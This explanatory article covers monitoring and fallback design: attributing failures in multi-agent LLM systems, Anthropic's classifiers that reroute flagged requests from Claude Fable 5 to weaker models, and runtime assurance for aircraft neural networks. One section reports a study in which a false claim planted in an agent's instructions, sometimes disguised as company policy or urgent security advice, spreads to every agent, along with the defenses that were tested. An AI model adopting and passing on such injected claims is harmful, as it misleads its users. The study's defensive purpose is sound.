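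A method that is often wrong about individual failures can still be useful. Across Magentic-One's logs, all three of the 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures, so engineers using any of them to decide which agent to improve next would have chosen correctly. On another set of natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method put the right step among its top three in 78% of cases, which would considerably shorten a person's search.

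### How one false claim spreads

Attribution is harder when agents repeat each other's errors, because many of them then show the same symptom. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for multi-agent systems. They planted one false claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, including in some teams with an agent that reviewed the work.

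Their model of the spread resembles a model of an epidemic. In each round, an agent that has not yet adopted the claim does so with probability

1 − ∏*ⱼ* (1 − β*sⱼ*),

where the product covers the agents whose messages it reads, *sⱼ* is the probability that agent *j* already holds the claim, and β is the chance that one such agent passes it on. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for teams in which everyone reads everyone else's messages. Reading one agent that holds the claim then gives a 37% chance of adopting it, and reading three gives 75%.

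How far an error spreads depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, a false claim from the supervising agent reached 100% of the team, but one from an ordinary worker reached only 9.7%. The supervisor is therefore the most useful agent to disengage, but also the hardest to do without, because the whole team depends on it.

Xie and colleagues instead remove the false claims and keep the agents running. Their software splits every message into single claims and records where each came from and which other claims support or contradict it. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the software returns the message and the evidence to the agent that wrote it for correction. It labels the remaining claims as uncertain and, depending on the setting, checks none, some or all of them against outside evidence. After too many failed corrections, a circuit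 breaker drops the false claim and lets the rest of the message through.

With the fastest setting, 89% of runs ended without the false claim in the final result, compared with 32% when agents only checked their own work. Self-checking added little on average, because runs without any defense would also average about 32%, according to the attack success rates that Xie and colleagues report. The average includes both plain false claims, which usually failed to spread even without a defense, and claims disguised as company policy or urgent security advice. For the disguised claims alone, the share of runs that ended without the false claim rose from about 2% with no defense to 86% with the fastest setting.

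This protection slowed each successful run from 92 seconds to 150 and used about two-thirds more tokens than self-checking. The strictest setting raised the overall rate to 94% but took 218 seconds and used nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest setting.

A rival defense that checked whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a usable result, compared with 88% when the defense removed single claims. Detection alone gave little protection. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but turned off the blocking, only 3% of runs stayed free of the false claim.

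### When a correct component makes the system worse

Another way to find the component that matters is to correct one component's output and rerun the rest of the system. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this with an image-captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). A detector lists words for what it detects in the image, a language model turns these words into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker chooses the best one. Paid online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, and other workers judged the final captions.

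| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The reranker could often choose a good caption even when earlier components had made mistakes. The best component to change is therefore not always the one where the errors begin.

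Some corrections made the captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses, produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A drop that small could be chance, but even so, the more accurate verbs brought no improvement. Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled, because the quality of one depends on how the others behave.

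Entanglement can be much stronger if one component has adapted to another's errors. Suppose the shop adds a model that estimates an item's damage from a photograph and always overestimates it by 20 percentage points. A second model, which sets the refund, has learned from past cases to subtract 20 points. If a $100 lamp has 50% damage, the first model estimates 70%, and the second still sets the correct refund of $50.

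A monitor then finds that every damage estimate is wrong and replaces the first model with a perfect one. The new model reports 50%, the second model still subtracts 20 points, and the customer gets $30. Every refund is now wrong, even though the damage estimates are correct. Testing the new model on its own would not have revealed this problem, so engineers should run a fallback through the whole chain and compare the final refunds before switching to it.

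### How accurate automatic disengagement must be

Switching off the wrong component costs twice, because the system loses a healthy part and the fault continues. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, and *a* the chance that the monitor then names the right component. Let *D* be the hourly cost of using the fallback, and *L* the hourly harm from the fault. Waiting costs *qL* an hour on average. Acting costs *D* + *q*(1 − *a*)*L*. Acting is therefore better when

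*qa* > *D* / *L*.

There is no single accuracy that every system needs. In the support assistant, with invented costs, it could vary as follows.

| Suspected component and fault | Fallback | *D* | *L* | Required *qa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, wrong policies | Yesterday's index | $2 | $50 | 4% |
| Refund tool, wrong payments | Queue for staff | $10 | $200 | 5% |
| Language model, clumsy replies | Much weaker model | $30 | $40 | 75% |

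If half of all alarms are real and the monitor names the right component 72% of the time, *qa* is 36%. This is easily enough to justify switching off the retriever or the refund tool automatically, but not the language model. For the retriever and the refund tool, using a poor attribution method with a fallback that causes little disruption is better than waiting two hours for a certain diagnosis.

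More evidence could justify replacing the language model too. Suppose the monitor examines ten failures with the same cause. If its mistakes were independent, it would identify the right component in more than half of them about 88% of the time, and there would be little doubt that the fault was real. But a monitor that misreads one log will probably misread similar ones, so the true figure would be lower.

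The formula also assumes that removing a healthy component does not make the fault worse. That assumption failed at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when engineers responding to a failure removed correct code and increased the damage. Entangled components carry the same risk, so the required accuracy is higher when engineers have not tested the fallback with the rest of the system.

Engineers can often test a suspicion before acting on it by replaying saved requests with one component at a time replaced by its fallback, while the refund tool only simulates payments. If the fault has lowered the share of good answers from 90% to 60% and a fallback restores it, about 30 requests per version are enough to show the difference. The assistant has five components, so this takes 180 requests, including 30 for the unchanged system. If a replacement brings no improvement, the original component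 may still be faulty, because the next component may have adapted to its errors. Testing every pair of components as well would take another 300 requests.

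## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a substitute model

Automatically replacing the support assistant's language model was hard to justify because the fallback was much weaker. Anthropic nevertheless makes this kind of replacement with its most capable public models. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it arranged for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer certain requests in Fable's place.

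A substitute model answers some requests to Claude Fable 5 because Fable 5 could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Anthropic said at the launch that separate AI models called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice.

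Each classifier is a monitor, but it judges the content of a request, not whether a component works. Fable 5 is healthy when the system switches it out. The switch affects one conversation, and Fable keeps running for everyone else. (Anthropic can also withdraw the whole model, and did so for a time after the launch before restoring access.)

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the cybersecurity check works in Opus 5, a later model. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request. If it flags something, a second model trained for the purpose judges the input and the output. The detector can use little compute and be oversensitive because the second model can correct its false alarms.

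### What happens to a flagged request

A guide for developers by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, describes the sequence.

1. **Block.** A classifier stops the request. Without a fallback, the developer's program receives a refusal, usually with its category.
2. **Retry.** If the developer has set a fallback, Anthropic's servers send the same request to Opus 4.8.
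3. **Partial output.** Sometimes the block comes while Fable's answer is already appearing on the user's screen. The text so far stays, a marker records the boundary, and Opus continues from there.
4. **Pinning.** Later turns in the conversation go straight to Opus. The flagged content is still in the history, so Fable's classifiers would probably block the next turn too.

A refusal comes with the normal success code, so a monitor that counts only error codes would report no problem even if Fable refused every request.

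In Anthropic's apps, the switch is on by default. Developers using the API have to request it on every call, which Bricken and colleagues warn is easy to miss. The code behind a "retry" button or the step after a tool call often builds its own request and can omit the setting. A user might then get an answer from Opus after typing a question, but a refusal after pressing "retry".

If the block interrupts a tool call, such as a refund instruction, the tool cannot parse the fragment. According to the guide, developers should discard such fragments. The substitute model can continue ordinary text more easily, although the finished answer then combines output from two models.

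When several agents work in one session, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus. Suppose one agent reads documents, another writes code and a third tests it. If a classifier flags something the first agent reads, Opus takes over the reading while Fable continues to write and test, now relying on a weaker model's summary. This can happen even if the user typed nothing suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads.

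### Which model wrote the answer

A developer's log can easily contain the wrong model name, for example when a program requests Fable 5 on all three turns of a conversation and a classifier blocks the second.

| Turn | Model requested | Marker in the answer | Usage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5 | None | Fable 5 |
| 2 | Fable 5 | Switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
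| 3 | Fable 5 | None | Opus 4.8 |

In a log of requested models, all three answers appear under Fable, although Opus wrote two of them. A count of markers misses the third turn, which has no marker because Opus handled it from the start. The reliable source is the `usage.iterations` field, which lists the models that worked on each turn.

If a classifier starts flagging more requests, Opus gives more of the answers and average quality may fall. Engineers who group their quality scores by requested model would then blame Fable for a change in the classifier. Anthropic could make the same mistake with user complaints.

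### How small error rates add up

At the launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that it had deliberately made them cautious, so that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. A rate of 5% of sessions can come from a very low rate per turn. If a classifier flags 0.25% of turns at random, the chance that it flags at least one turn in a conversation of 20 is

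1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9%. An agent that takes 200 turns would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. Flags are not really independent, since someone studying for a biology exam asks many similar questions. At the same rate per turn, flags would therefore affect fewer conversations, but some users would meet them constantly.

Pinning increases the effect. In the 20-turn example, Opus answers the flagged turn and every turn after it, so a flag rate of one turn in 400 results in Opus replacing Fable on about one turn in 39 (2.6%).

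Most alarms will be false if dangerous requests are rare, even with an accurate classifier. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags about 25 harmless ones and one dangerous one, so only 3.8% of alarms are real. By the rule from the previous section, switching is still worthwhile if answering a dangerous request does more than about 26 times as much harm as giving someone a weaker answer. Helping with a biological weapon easily meets that condition. A good substitute makes the condition easier to meet, because each false alarm then does the user little harm.

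The calculation assumes that the substitute's answer to a dangerous request does no harm, so the substitute has to be less capable in the relevant field or have its own safeguards.

### Retraining the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about health and schoolwork. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains how the company narrowed the block. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology-related switches fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable to interpret a lab result, but requests about professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology still go to a substitute model.

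The effect on the total number of switches depends on how many concerned biology, which Anthropic does not report. If half did, an overall rate of 5% of sessions would fall to about 2.9%.

The 85% figure also covers all biology switches, not just false alarms. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that people could misuse, but it gives no rate of missed faults. The figure therefore shows a clear gain in convenience, but not how much protection declined, if at all.

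Some false alarms now cost customers money as well. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for the input of a request that it blocked before the model produced any output. By September 2026, it was charging for such requests in biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models, partly to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It chose these categories because they have the lowest false alarm rates. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free, which implies that false alarms are more common in that category.

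### Benchmark scores with two authors

The switch caused trouble for companies that test AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. In the other, every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With Opus 4.8 as substitute | Refusals counted as failures |
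|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the questions in Fable's place, or about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. The higher score describes what a customer gets with the fallback and the lower score what a customer gets without it, so neither measures Fable's knowledge of science.

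Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Fable switched to the substitute model on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. That is higher than the share of sessions reported at launch, probably because benchmarks contain more science than everyday use.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, 17.6% of those that involved Opus, and 22.0% overall. These pass rates imply that Opus took part in about 15% of tasks, which does not match the refusal rate. The evaluators may have counted refusals and switched tasks differently.

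The article also states that a flagged request never reached Fable. That cannot always be true, because the developer guide explains how to handle a block that arrives partway through Fable's answer.

### A chain of substitutes

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had extended the arrangement to newer models and was choosing the substitute by subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that the Opus models have substitutes too.

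| Model in use | Substitute for flagged biology requests | Substitute for flagged cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | None, with safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |

Choosing the substitute model by subject makes sense because a model can be safe enough in one field but not in another. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so it can answer biology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer. But Opus 5 is skilled enough at cybersecurity that Anthropic prefers the older Opus 4.8 for riskier requests in that field.

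A flagged request doesn't always go to a substitute model. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. If Opus 4.8 also blocks a request, the user has to change the request. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they decide what to do. Someone who needs Fable's full ability for a long programming task may prefer this to finding out later that another model did part of the work.

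### When the substitute fails too

According to Bricken and colleagues, if the substitute, Opus, is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the program gets a refusal and the name of a model it can try directly. The system therefore fails closed. If it failed open, Fable would answer the requests that Anthropic wants to keep from it.

On 3 September 2026, many Claude models had raised error rates at the same time. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, lists Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the affected models. At 15:25 UTC, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the two substitutes, still had problems. For up to 51 minutes, until the problems ended at 16:16, Fable could answer ordinary requests normally, but flagged requests went to models with raised error rates.

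Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) records an earlier case, in which Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 all had errors for almost three hours on 24 August. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) covers an incident on 21 July and mentions only Fable in its title. In a case like that, Opus could have taken over all of Fable's work. Developers would have had to arrange this themselves, however, because the switch in the guide responds to a classifier's block, not to a server error.

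A model from another company should be a more independent backup, but three other services also had trouble on the morning of 3 September.

| Service | Time of the trouble (UTC) | Published cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:00 | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, with further errors later | A routing error |
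| Gemini | About 14:45 to 15:15, according to user reports | None, and Google confirmed no general outage |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the causes and the times for ChatGPT, as well as when Claude's trouble ended and how long Grok's lasted. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok. The times for Gemini come from a Slovenian report, Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

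No provider has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologized to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI but has not said whether its own trouble was related. The lease shows that two competing services can share equipment without most of their customers knowing, but not that the shared equipment caused both failures.

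The timing alone is not proof either. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives uptimes over 90 days of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. If the two failed independently, the expected time with both down would be

0.0036 × 0.006 × 90 days ≈ 2.8 minutes.

On the morning of 3 September, the Claude and ChatGPT outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, as much as independent failures would produce in about three years. This is unusual, and more so because Grok also failed, but coincidences of this size do happen. Whether or not the failures were related, the effect was the same for a customer who relied on ChatGPT as a backup for Claude.

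Products that offer several companies' models also had problems. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) records more than two hours of problems at Cursor, a programming tool. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor attributed its problems to failures of both Claude and Grok.

Single outages are much more common than overlapping ones. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted six days of major disruption at leading AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

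Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when user reports exceeded ten times the service's normal daily number. This measure gives little indication of how long a service was down. The threshold also varies between services, from just over 200 reports for one that usually gets 20 a day to more than 20,000 for one that usually gets 2,000. The increase from six to 51 is large enough to suggest a real problem, but the ranking of the services is less certain.

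### Moving traffic to a service that is nearly full

A healthy backup can still fail if too much traffic moves to it at once. Suppose two providers can each answer 100 requests a second, and the first fails when it is handling 60 and the second is handling 85. If half of the first provider's traffic moves to the second, the second receives 115 requests a second, and at least 15 of them must fail.

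Retries make this worse. If customers' programs retry each failed request up to twice, the second provider receives about 203 attempts a second but can still answer only 100. Rejecting an attempt also takes work. If it takes a tenth as much work as answering one, attempts rise to about 235 a second and answers fall to about 85, no more than the second provider answered before the first one failed. About 26% of the 115 requests never get an answer, including many from the second provider's own customers, who had no problem before the first provider's customers switched to it.

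The second provider can avoid most of this by admitting only 15 of the 30 new requests and rejecting the rest with as little computation as possible. Circuit breakers in the customers' programs would also help by stopping the retries. But neither measure adds capacity. To serve all 115 requests, the second provider would have needed room for 30 more requests a second, and it had room for only 15.

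Such overloads do occur. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July a routing change sent much more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. Requests failed or timed out for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. OpenAI now plans to limit how much traffic a staged change can move at once. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), a configuration mismatch overloaded some of the company's servers in January, causing about two hours of trouble across two incidents. Both companies had enough total capacity, but too much traffic went to one part of it.

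ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions users on X who thought the same thing had happened between companies on 3 September, with people moving from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloading it. ChatGPT did fail more than an hour after the other two. But OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error, and without traffic figures the idea remains a guess.

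### The argument against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argued in *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems* that fallbacks often do more harm than good. A fallback seldom runs, so its bugs stay hidden until an emergency, when the rest of the system is already under strain. His main example is an old failure of Amazon's website. Web servers kept a local copy of delivery times and queried a database if the copy became unavailable. When the copies failed on all the servers at around the same time, the queries overwhelmed the database and brought down the whole site. Without the fallback, customers would still have seen product pages, but with no delivery times.

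Gabrielson prefers to make the main path more reliable or to let the caller handle the error. If a system must have a second path, he recommends using both all the time so that engineers discover problems during normal operation.

The switch from Fable to Opus largely meets that condition. Customers use Opus models directly every day, and the classifiers regularly send those models conversations that began on Fable. If the handover stopped working, users would notice within minutes. A backup model that a company configured a year ago and has never used is much closer to what Gabrielson had in mind.

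But daily use tests only the parts of a program that have the fallback setting, so a forgotten "retry" button can remain broken for months. It also tests the substitute only at normal load. If Opus usually handles 5% of Fable's conversations, a failure that sent it all of them would multiply that traffic by 20. Engineers who want to rely on Opus during an outage would have to test the higher load separately, by moving a growing share of Fable's traffic to Opus at a quiet hour and stopping when response times begin to rise.

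## Backup controllers for neural networks in aircraft

Gabrielson objected that bugs in a fallback stay hidden until an emergency. In run-time assurance, which grew out of the Simplex architecture, aviation engineers deal with this by proving in advance that the fallback works. They can then leave the everyday controller unproven.

The main reference is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, which publishes technical standards, first issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026.

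### Which parts need proof

| Part in F3269 | What it does | Needs proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation, and may be a neural network | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other proven parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's state or the network's output with a threshold | Yes |
| Switch | Passes exactly one controller's output to the aircraft | Yes |
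| Recovery function | Takes over as the backup and keeps the aircraft within safe limits | Yes |

"Proof" here means evidence that aviation authorities accept, such as requirements traced to tests. It is seldom a mathematical proof. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* how much evidence designers need. If the network's job demands the strictest level of assurance, the other four parts must meet that level instead of the network.

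Engineers don't have to prove the network safe, for which aviation has no settled method, because its output reaches the aircraft only through the switch. They can also retrain it after certification with little new paperwork, which is much of the commercial appeal. Cofer (2023), of the aerospace company Collins, presented an analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an approaching one at the minimum distance. After the analysis found this fault, someone still had to produce a network without it.

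The unproven controller can also be a person. ASTM's example is the ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16s. The pilot flies until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then steers it clear, and the pilot regains control once no terrain lies ahead.

F3269 uses two limits. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the monitor hands control to the backup, which may bring the aircraft back inside that limit or merely hold it safely between the two. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, run-time assurance has failed.

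### From camera image to steering

The best-documented example is a compound AI system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centerline of a runway and has one learned component. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), from a joint project of NASA and Boeing, describes tests of the system in a flight simulator.

1. A camera on the wing photographs the runway.
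2. A neural network turns each image into two numbers, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway.
3. An ordinary controller turns these numbers into steering commands. Another keeps the speed low and constant.
4. A monitor called R2U2 reads the system's signals once or ten times a second and checks them against a list of rules.
5. If an important rule fails, a switch replaces the network with a fallback.

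The limits in these rules come from SYSAI, a program that chooses which tests to run. A simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions is impossible. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next runs, choosing those that should reveal the most about the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

The first tests varied the starting position and heading in clear weather at 9 a.m. Almost every run strayed more than 30 feet (9 m) from the centerline, about half strayed more than 40 feet (12 m), and none strayed more than 50 feet (15 m). Runs that started left of the centerline went better than runs that started right of it. Success also depended heavily on the time of day. The network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow on the runway caused it to make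 errors.

In a later study, He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), list 28 rules for the monitor. These are typical:

| What the rule covers | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Position | An aircraft near the right edge must not keep pointing right for more than 10 seconds |
| Network output | The estimates must neither freeze nor jump |
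| Surroundings | The system runs only between 9:00 and 14:30, and not in fog |
| Camera | Dirt must not cover certain parts of the lens for long |
| Switch | Control must not pass back and forth too often |

Testing showed that a speck on the lens did no harm in most places, but specks near the horizon or close to the front wheel could make the network fail. A monitor that reacted to every speck of a certain size would cause many false alarms, so R2U2 compares the speck's position with a map of the dangerous areas.

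He and colleagues describe three fallbacks. The simplest is to stop the aircraft, and another is to call a remote operator. The third is dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known one and the speed and heading since then. Its error grows quickly enough that dead reckoning can guide the aircraft briefly but not for a whole three-minute run. At 5 m/s, a heading error of one degree moves the estimate about 5 m sideways in a minute.

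The 2024 version also has a second neural network, which performs worse than the first overall but tolerates dirt better. The monitor switches to it when dirt covers a dangerous area, and uses the proven fallback only if neither network is good enough. This keeps the aircraft moving more often. But the second network is also unproven, and if it fails too, the monitor needs time to switch again.

These tests followed earlier work under the Assured Autonomy program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Collins Aerospace planted a defect in the learned component of Boeing's taxiing system, and the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The networks used in that demonstration and in the NASA simulations are now outdated, and training on images from every hour of the day would probably fix the problem with shadows. But the calculation that determines when the monitor acts doesn't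 depend on the network.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centerline. In the worst case it drifts sideways at 1.5 m/s, the monitor and the switch take 0.5 seconds to act, and the aircraft drifts another 3 m before the backup has stopped it. The monitor must then act at

10 − (1.5 × 0.5) − 3 = 6.25 m.

The 3 m is the sideways drift of an aircraft that brakes evenly to a halt in four seconds. On a wet runway it might need eight seconds and drift 6 m, which would lower the threshold to 3.25 m. At half the taxiing speed on a dry runway, the aircraft would be drifting at 0.75 m/s when it began to brake. It would stop in two seconds and drift only 0.75 m in that time, so the threshold would rise to about 8.9 m. ASTM allows thresholds that change with the conditions, as long as designers add a margin for errors in recalculating them.

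Any further delay lowers the threshold. A monitor that reads the signals once a second may detect a fault a second late, which reduces the threshold from 6.25 to 4.75 m. Waiting to see whether a problem persists has the same effect. He and colleagues tolerate out-of-range network outputs that last less than two seconds, since the steering controller smooths them out. In this example, a two-second wait would lower the threshold to 3.25 m. They also raise an alarm if the heading is off by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. At 5 m/s, their speed limit, the aircraft could drift 8.7 m in that time, so this rule alone would act too late under a 10 m limit.

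Some aircraft need a much stricter limit. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets a 2 m limit on how far a taxiing unmanned aircraft may stray. With the figures above, the formula gives −1.75 m, so no monitor could act early enough. At half the speed, it gives about 0.9 m.

Uncertainty about the position lowers the threshold again. If the measured position can be wrong by 1 m, an aircraft that seems to be 5.25 m from the centerline may be at 6.25 m, so the monitor has to act at 5.25 m. The following table shows how this affects false alarms. It assumes that the aircraft's position relative to the centerline has a standard deviation of 1.5 m under a healthy network, that engineers lower the threshold by three standard deviations of the measurement error, and that a run contains 18 independent readings.

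| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Threshold | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 m | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.5 m | 4.75 m | 1 in 21 |
| 1 m | 3.25 m | 3 in 4 |

The error both brings the threshold closer to normal behavior and makes the readings more scattered. With an error of 1 m, the system would be useless at this speed. At half the speed, the false alarm rate would fall to about 4%, even though each run would take twice as long.

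### What the guarantee assumes

With a threshold derived this way, the aircraft stays within 10 m whatever the network does. A network that produced random numbers would make the aircraft stop constantly but could not steer it off the runway. The guarantee covers only the 10 m limit, not whether the aircraft reaches its destination. Stopping can also be dangerous, because another aircraft may be about to land. The safety requirements for taxiing in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) therefore include avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway.

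The monitor's limits and code both have to be correct. A rule from He and Schumann lets the network steer until 14:30, although they found that its performance dropped after 14:00, and the 2022 study had put the end of the satisfactory period at about 13:00. R2U2 could enforce this rule perfectly and still leave the network in control for half an hour or more of poor performance. Another rule in their list tells the system to switch to the first network when the first network is already active, while the formula beside it refers to the second. Certification should catch such mistakes, but they can occur even in a list of a few dozen short rules.

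The monitor's sensors also have to be independent of the network, and the NASA design is weak in this respect. In He and Schumann's list of signals, the running estimate of sideways position comes from the network. The navigation system supplies only the starting position and heading, and the speed along the runway. If the network's estimate stayed on the centerline while the aircraft drifted away, the rule about the right edge would never trigger. The rules against frozen or jumping outputs might catch the fault, but they would miss a wrong estimate that varied smoothly.

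The third assumption is that the backup works from whatever state the aircraft is in when it takes over. Dead reckoning may not work if its last known position came from the faulty network. Braking is a better last resort because it doesn't require a position estimate, but the assumed drift must be the true worst case. At 5 m/s, a sideways drift of 1.5 m/s means the aircraft is pointing about 17 degrees off course. At 30 degrees, it would drift at 2.5 m/s, and the threshold would have to be 3.75 m.

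Nagarajan and colleagues turn these assumptions into a procedure. For every condition in which the network is meant to operate, designers check that a monitor can detect its misbehavior and that a backup can then keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or prohibit the network from operating in that condition. For example, if a terminal building blocks satellite navigation on part of a taxiway and the monitor has no other source of position, the network may not steer there, even if it performs well.

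The Collins slides raise a more basic doubt about whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. In the example above, the monitor needs a trusted position accurate to within half a meter. An ordinary controller could probably steer by that position, so the network would add little. The best reply is that a monitor can combine several sources, none of which would be good enough to steer by, because it only has to detect that the aircraft is approaching the edge, and the backup only has to brake. This works for following a line, but a simple check is much harder to find for spotting a vehicle on the runway, because checking whether the network has missed something takes another detector that is at least as good.

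### Inputs the network has never seen

A network usually gives an answer even when an image resembles nothing in its training data. Engineers can look for such images directly or use easily measured proxies. He and Schumann use proxies, setting limits on brightness, blur, time of day and starting position. These checks need only simple code, but they miss any difference that no one anticipated. Time of day, for instance, is a proxy for the direction of the aircraft's shadow, which would fall in the camera's view at different hours on a runway that points another way.

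More general detectors compare an input with the training data as a whole. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) recommends placing them wherever a failure could do harm, including between two networks in a chain, so that the second does not build on the first one's mistakes. A detector is also easier to test than the network it monitors, because engineers can alter familiar images and count how many the detector flags without knowing the right answer for any of them. A detector that catches artificial fog might still miss a shadow, however, and the paper cautions that researchers do not yet fully understand when such detectors work.

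A detector of this kind cannot replace the position monitor where a guarantee is needed, because an aircraft can drift toward the edge while every image looks familiar. However, it may act sooner. At 3 p.m. it could stop the network from taking over at all, whereas the position monitor would act only after the aircraft had drifted 6.25 m.

### Switching back and forth

Returning control to a network that is still faulty can cause repeated switching. Suppose the backup steers the aircraft back toward the centerline instead of stopping it, and the monitor re-engages the network as soon as the aircraft's distance from the centerline falls below 6.25 m. If the network is still faulty, the aircraft immediately drifts out again, and control passes back and forth several times a minute. Each switch can jerk the steering. ASTM advises designers to prevent such frequent switching and requires them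 to prevent harmful jolts during a switch.

One remedy is a stricter limit for returning. In He and colleagues' heading rule, an error above 10 degrees counts as a problem until it falls to 8 degrees or less. Another remedy is a waiting period. In a 2023 version of their study, He and Schumann let the monitor switch to the second network only if the image has been too blurred for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the last 20 seconds.

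A stricter limit slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the network gets control back at 2 m and drifts outward at 1.5 m/s, it reaches 6.25 m again in under three seconds. Each return to the network tests whether it has recovered, like a circuit breaker's trial call, but a failed test here moves an aircraft. After two or three such failures, the monitor should keep the network out for the rest of the run.

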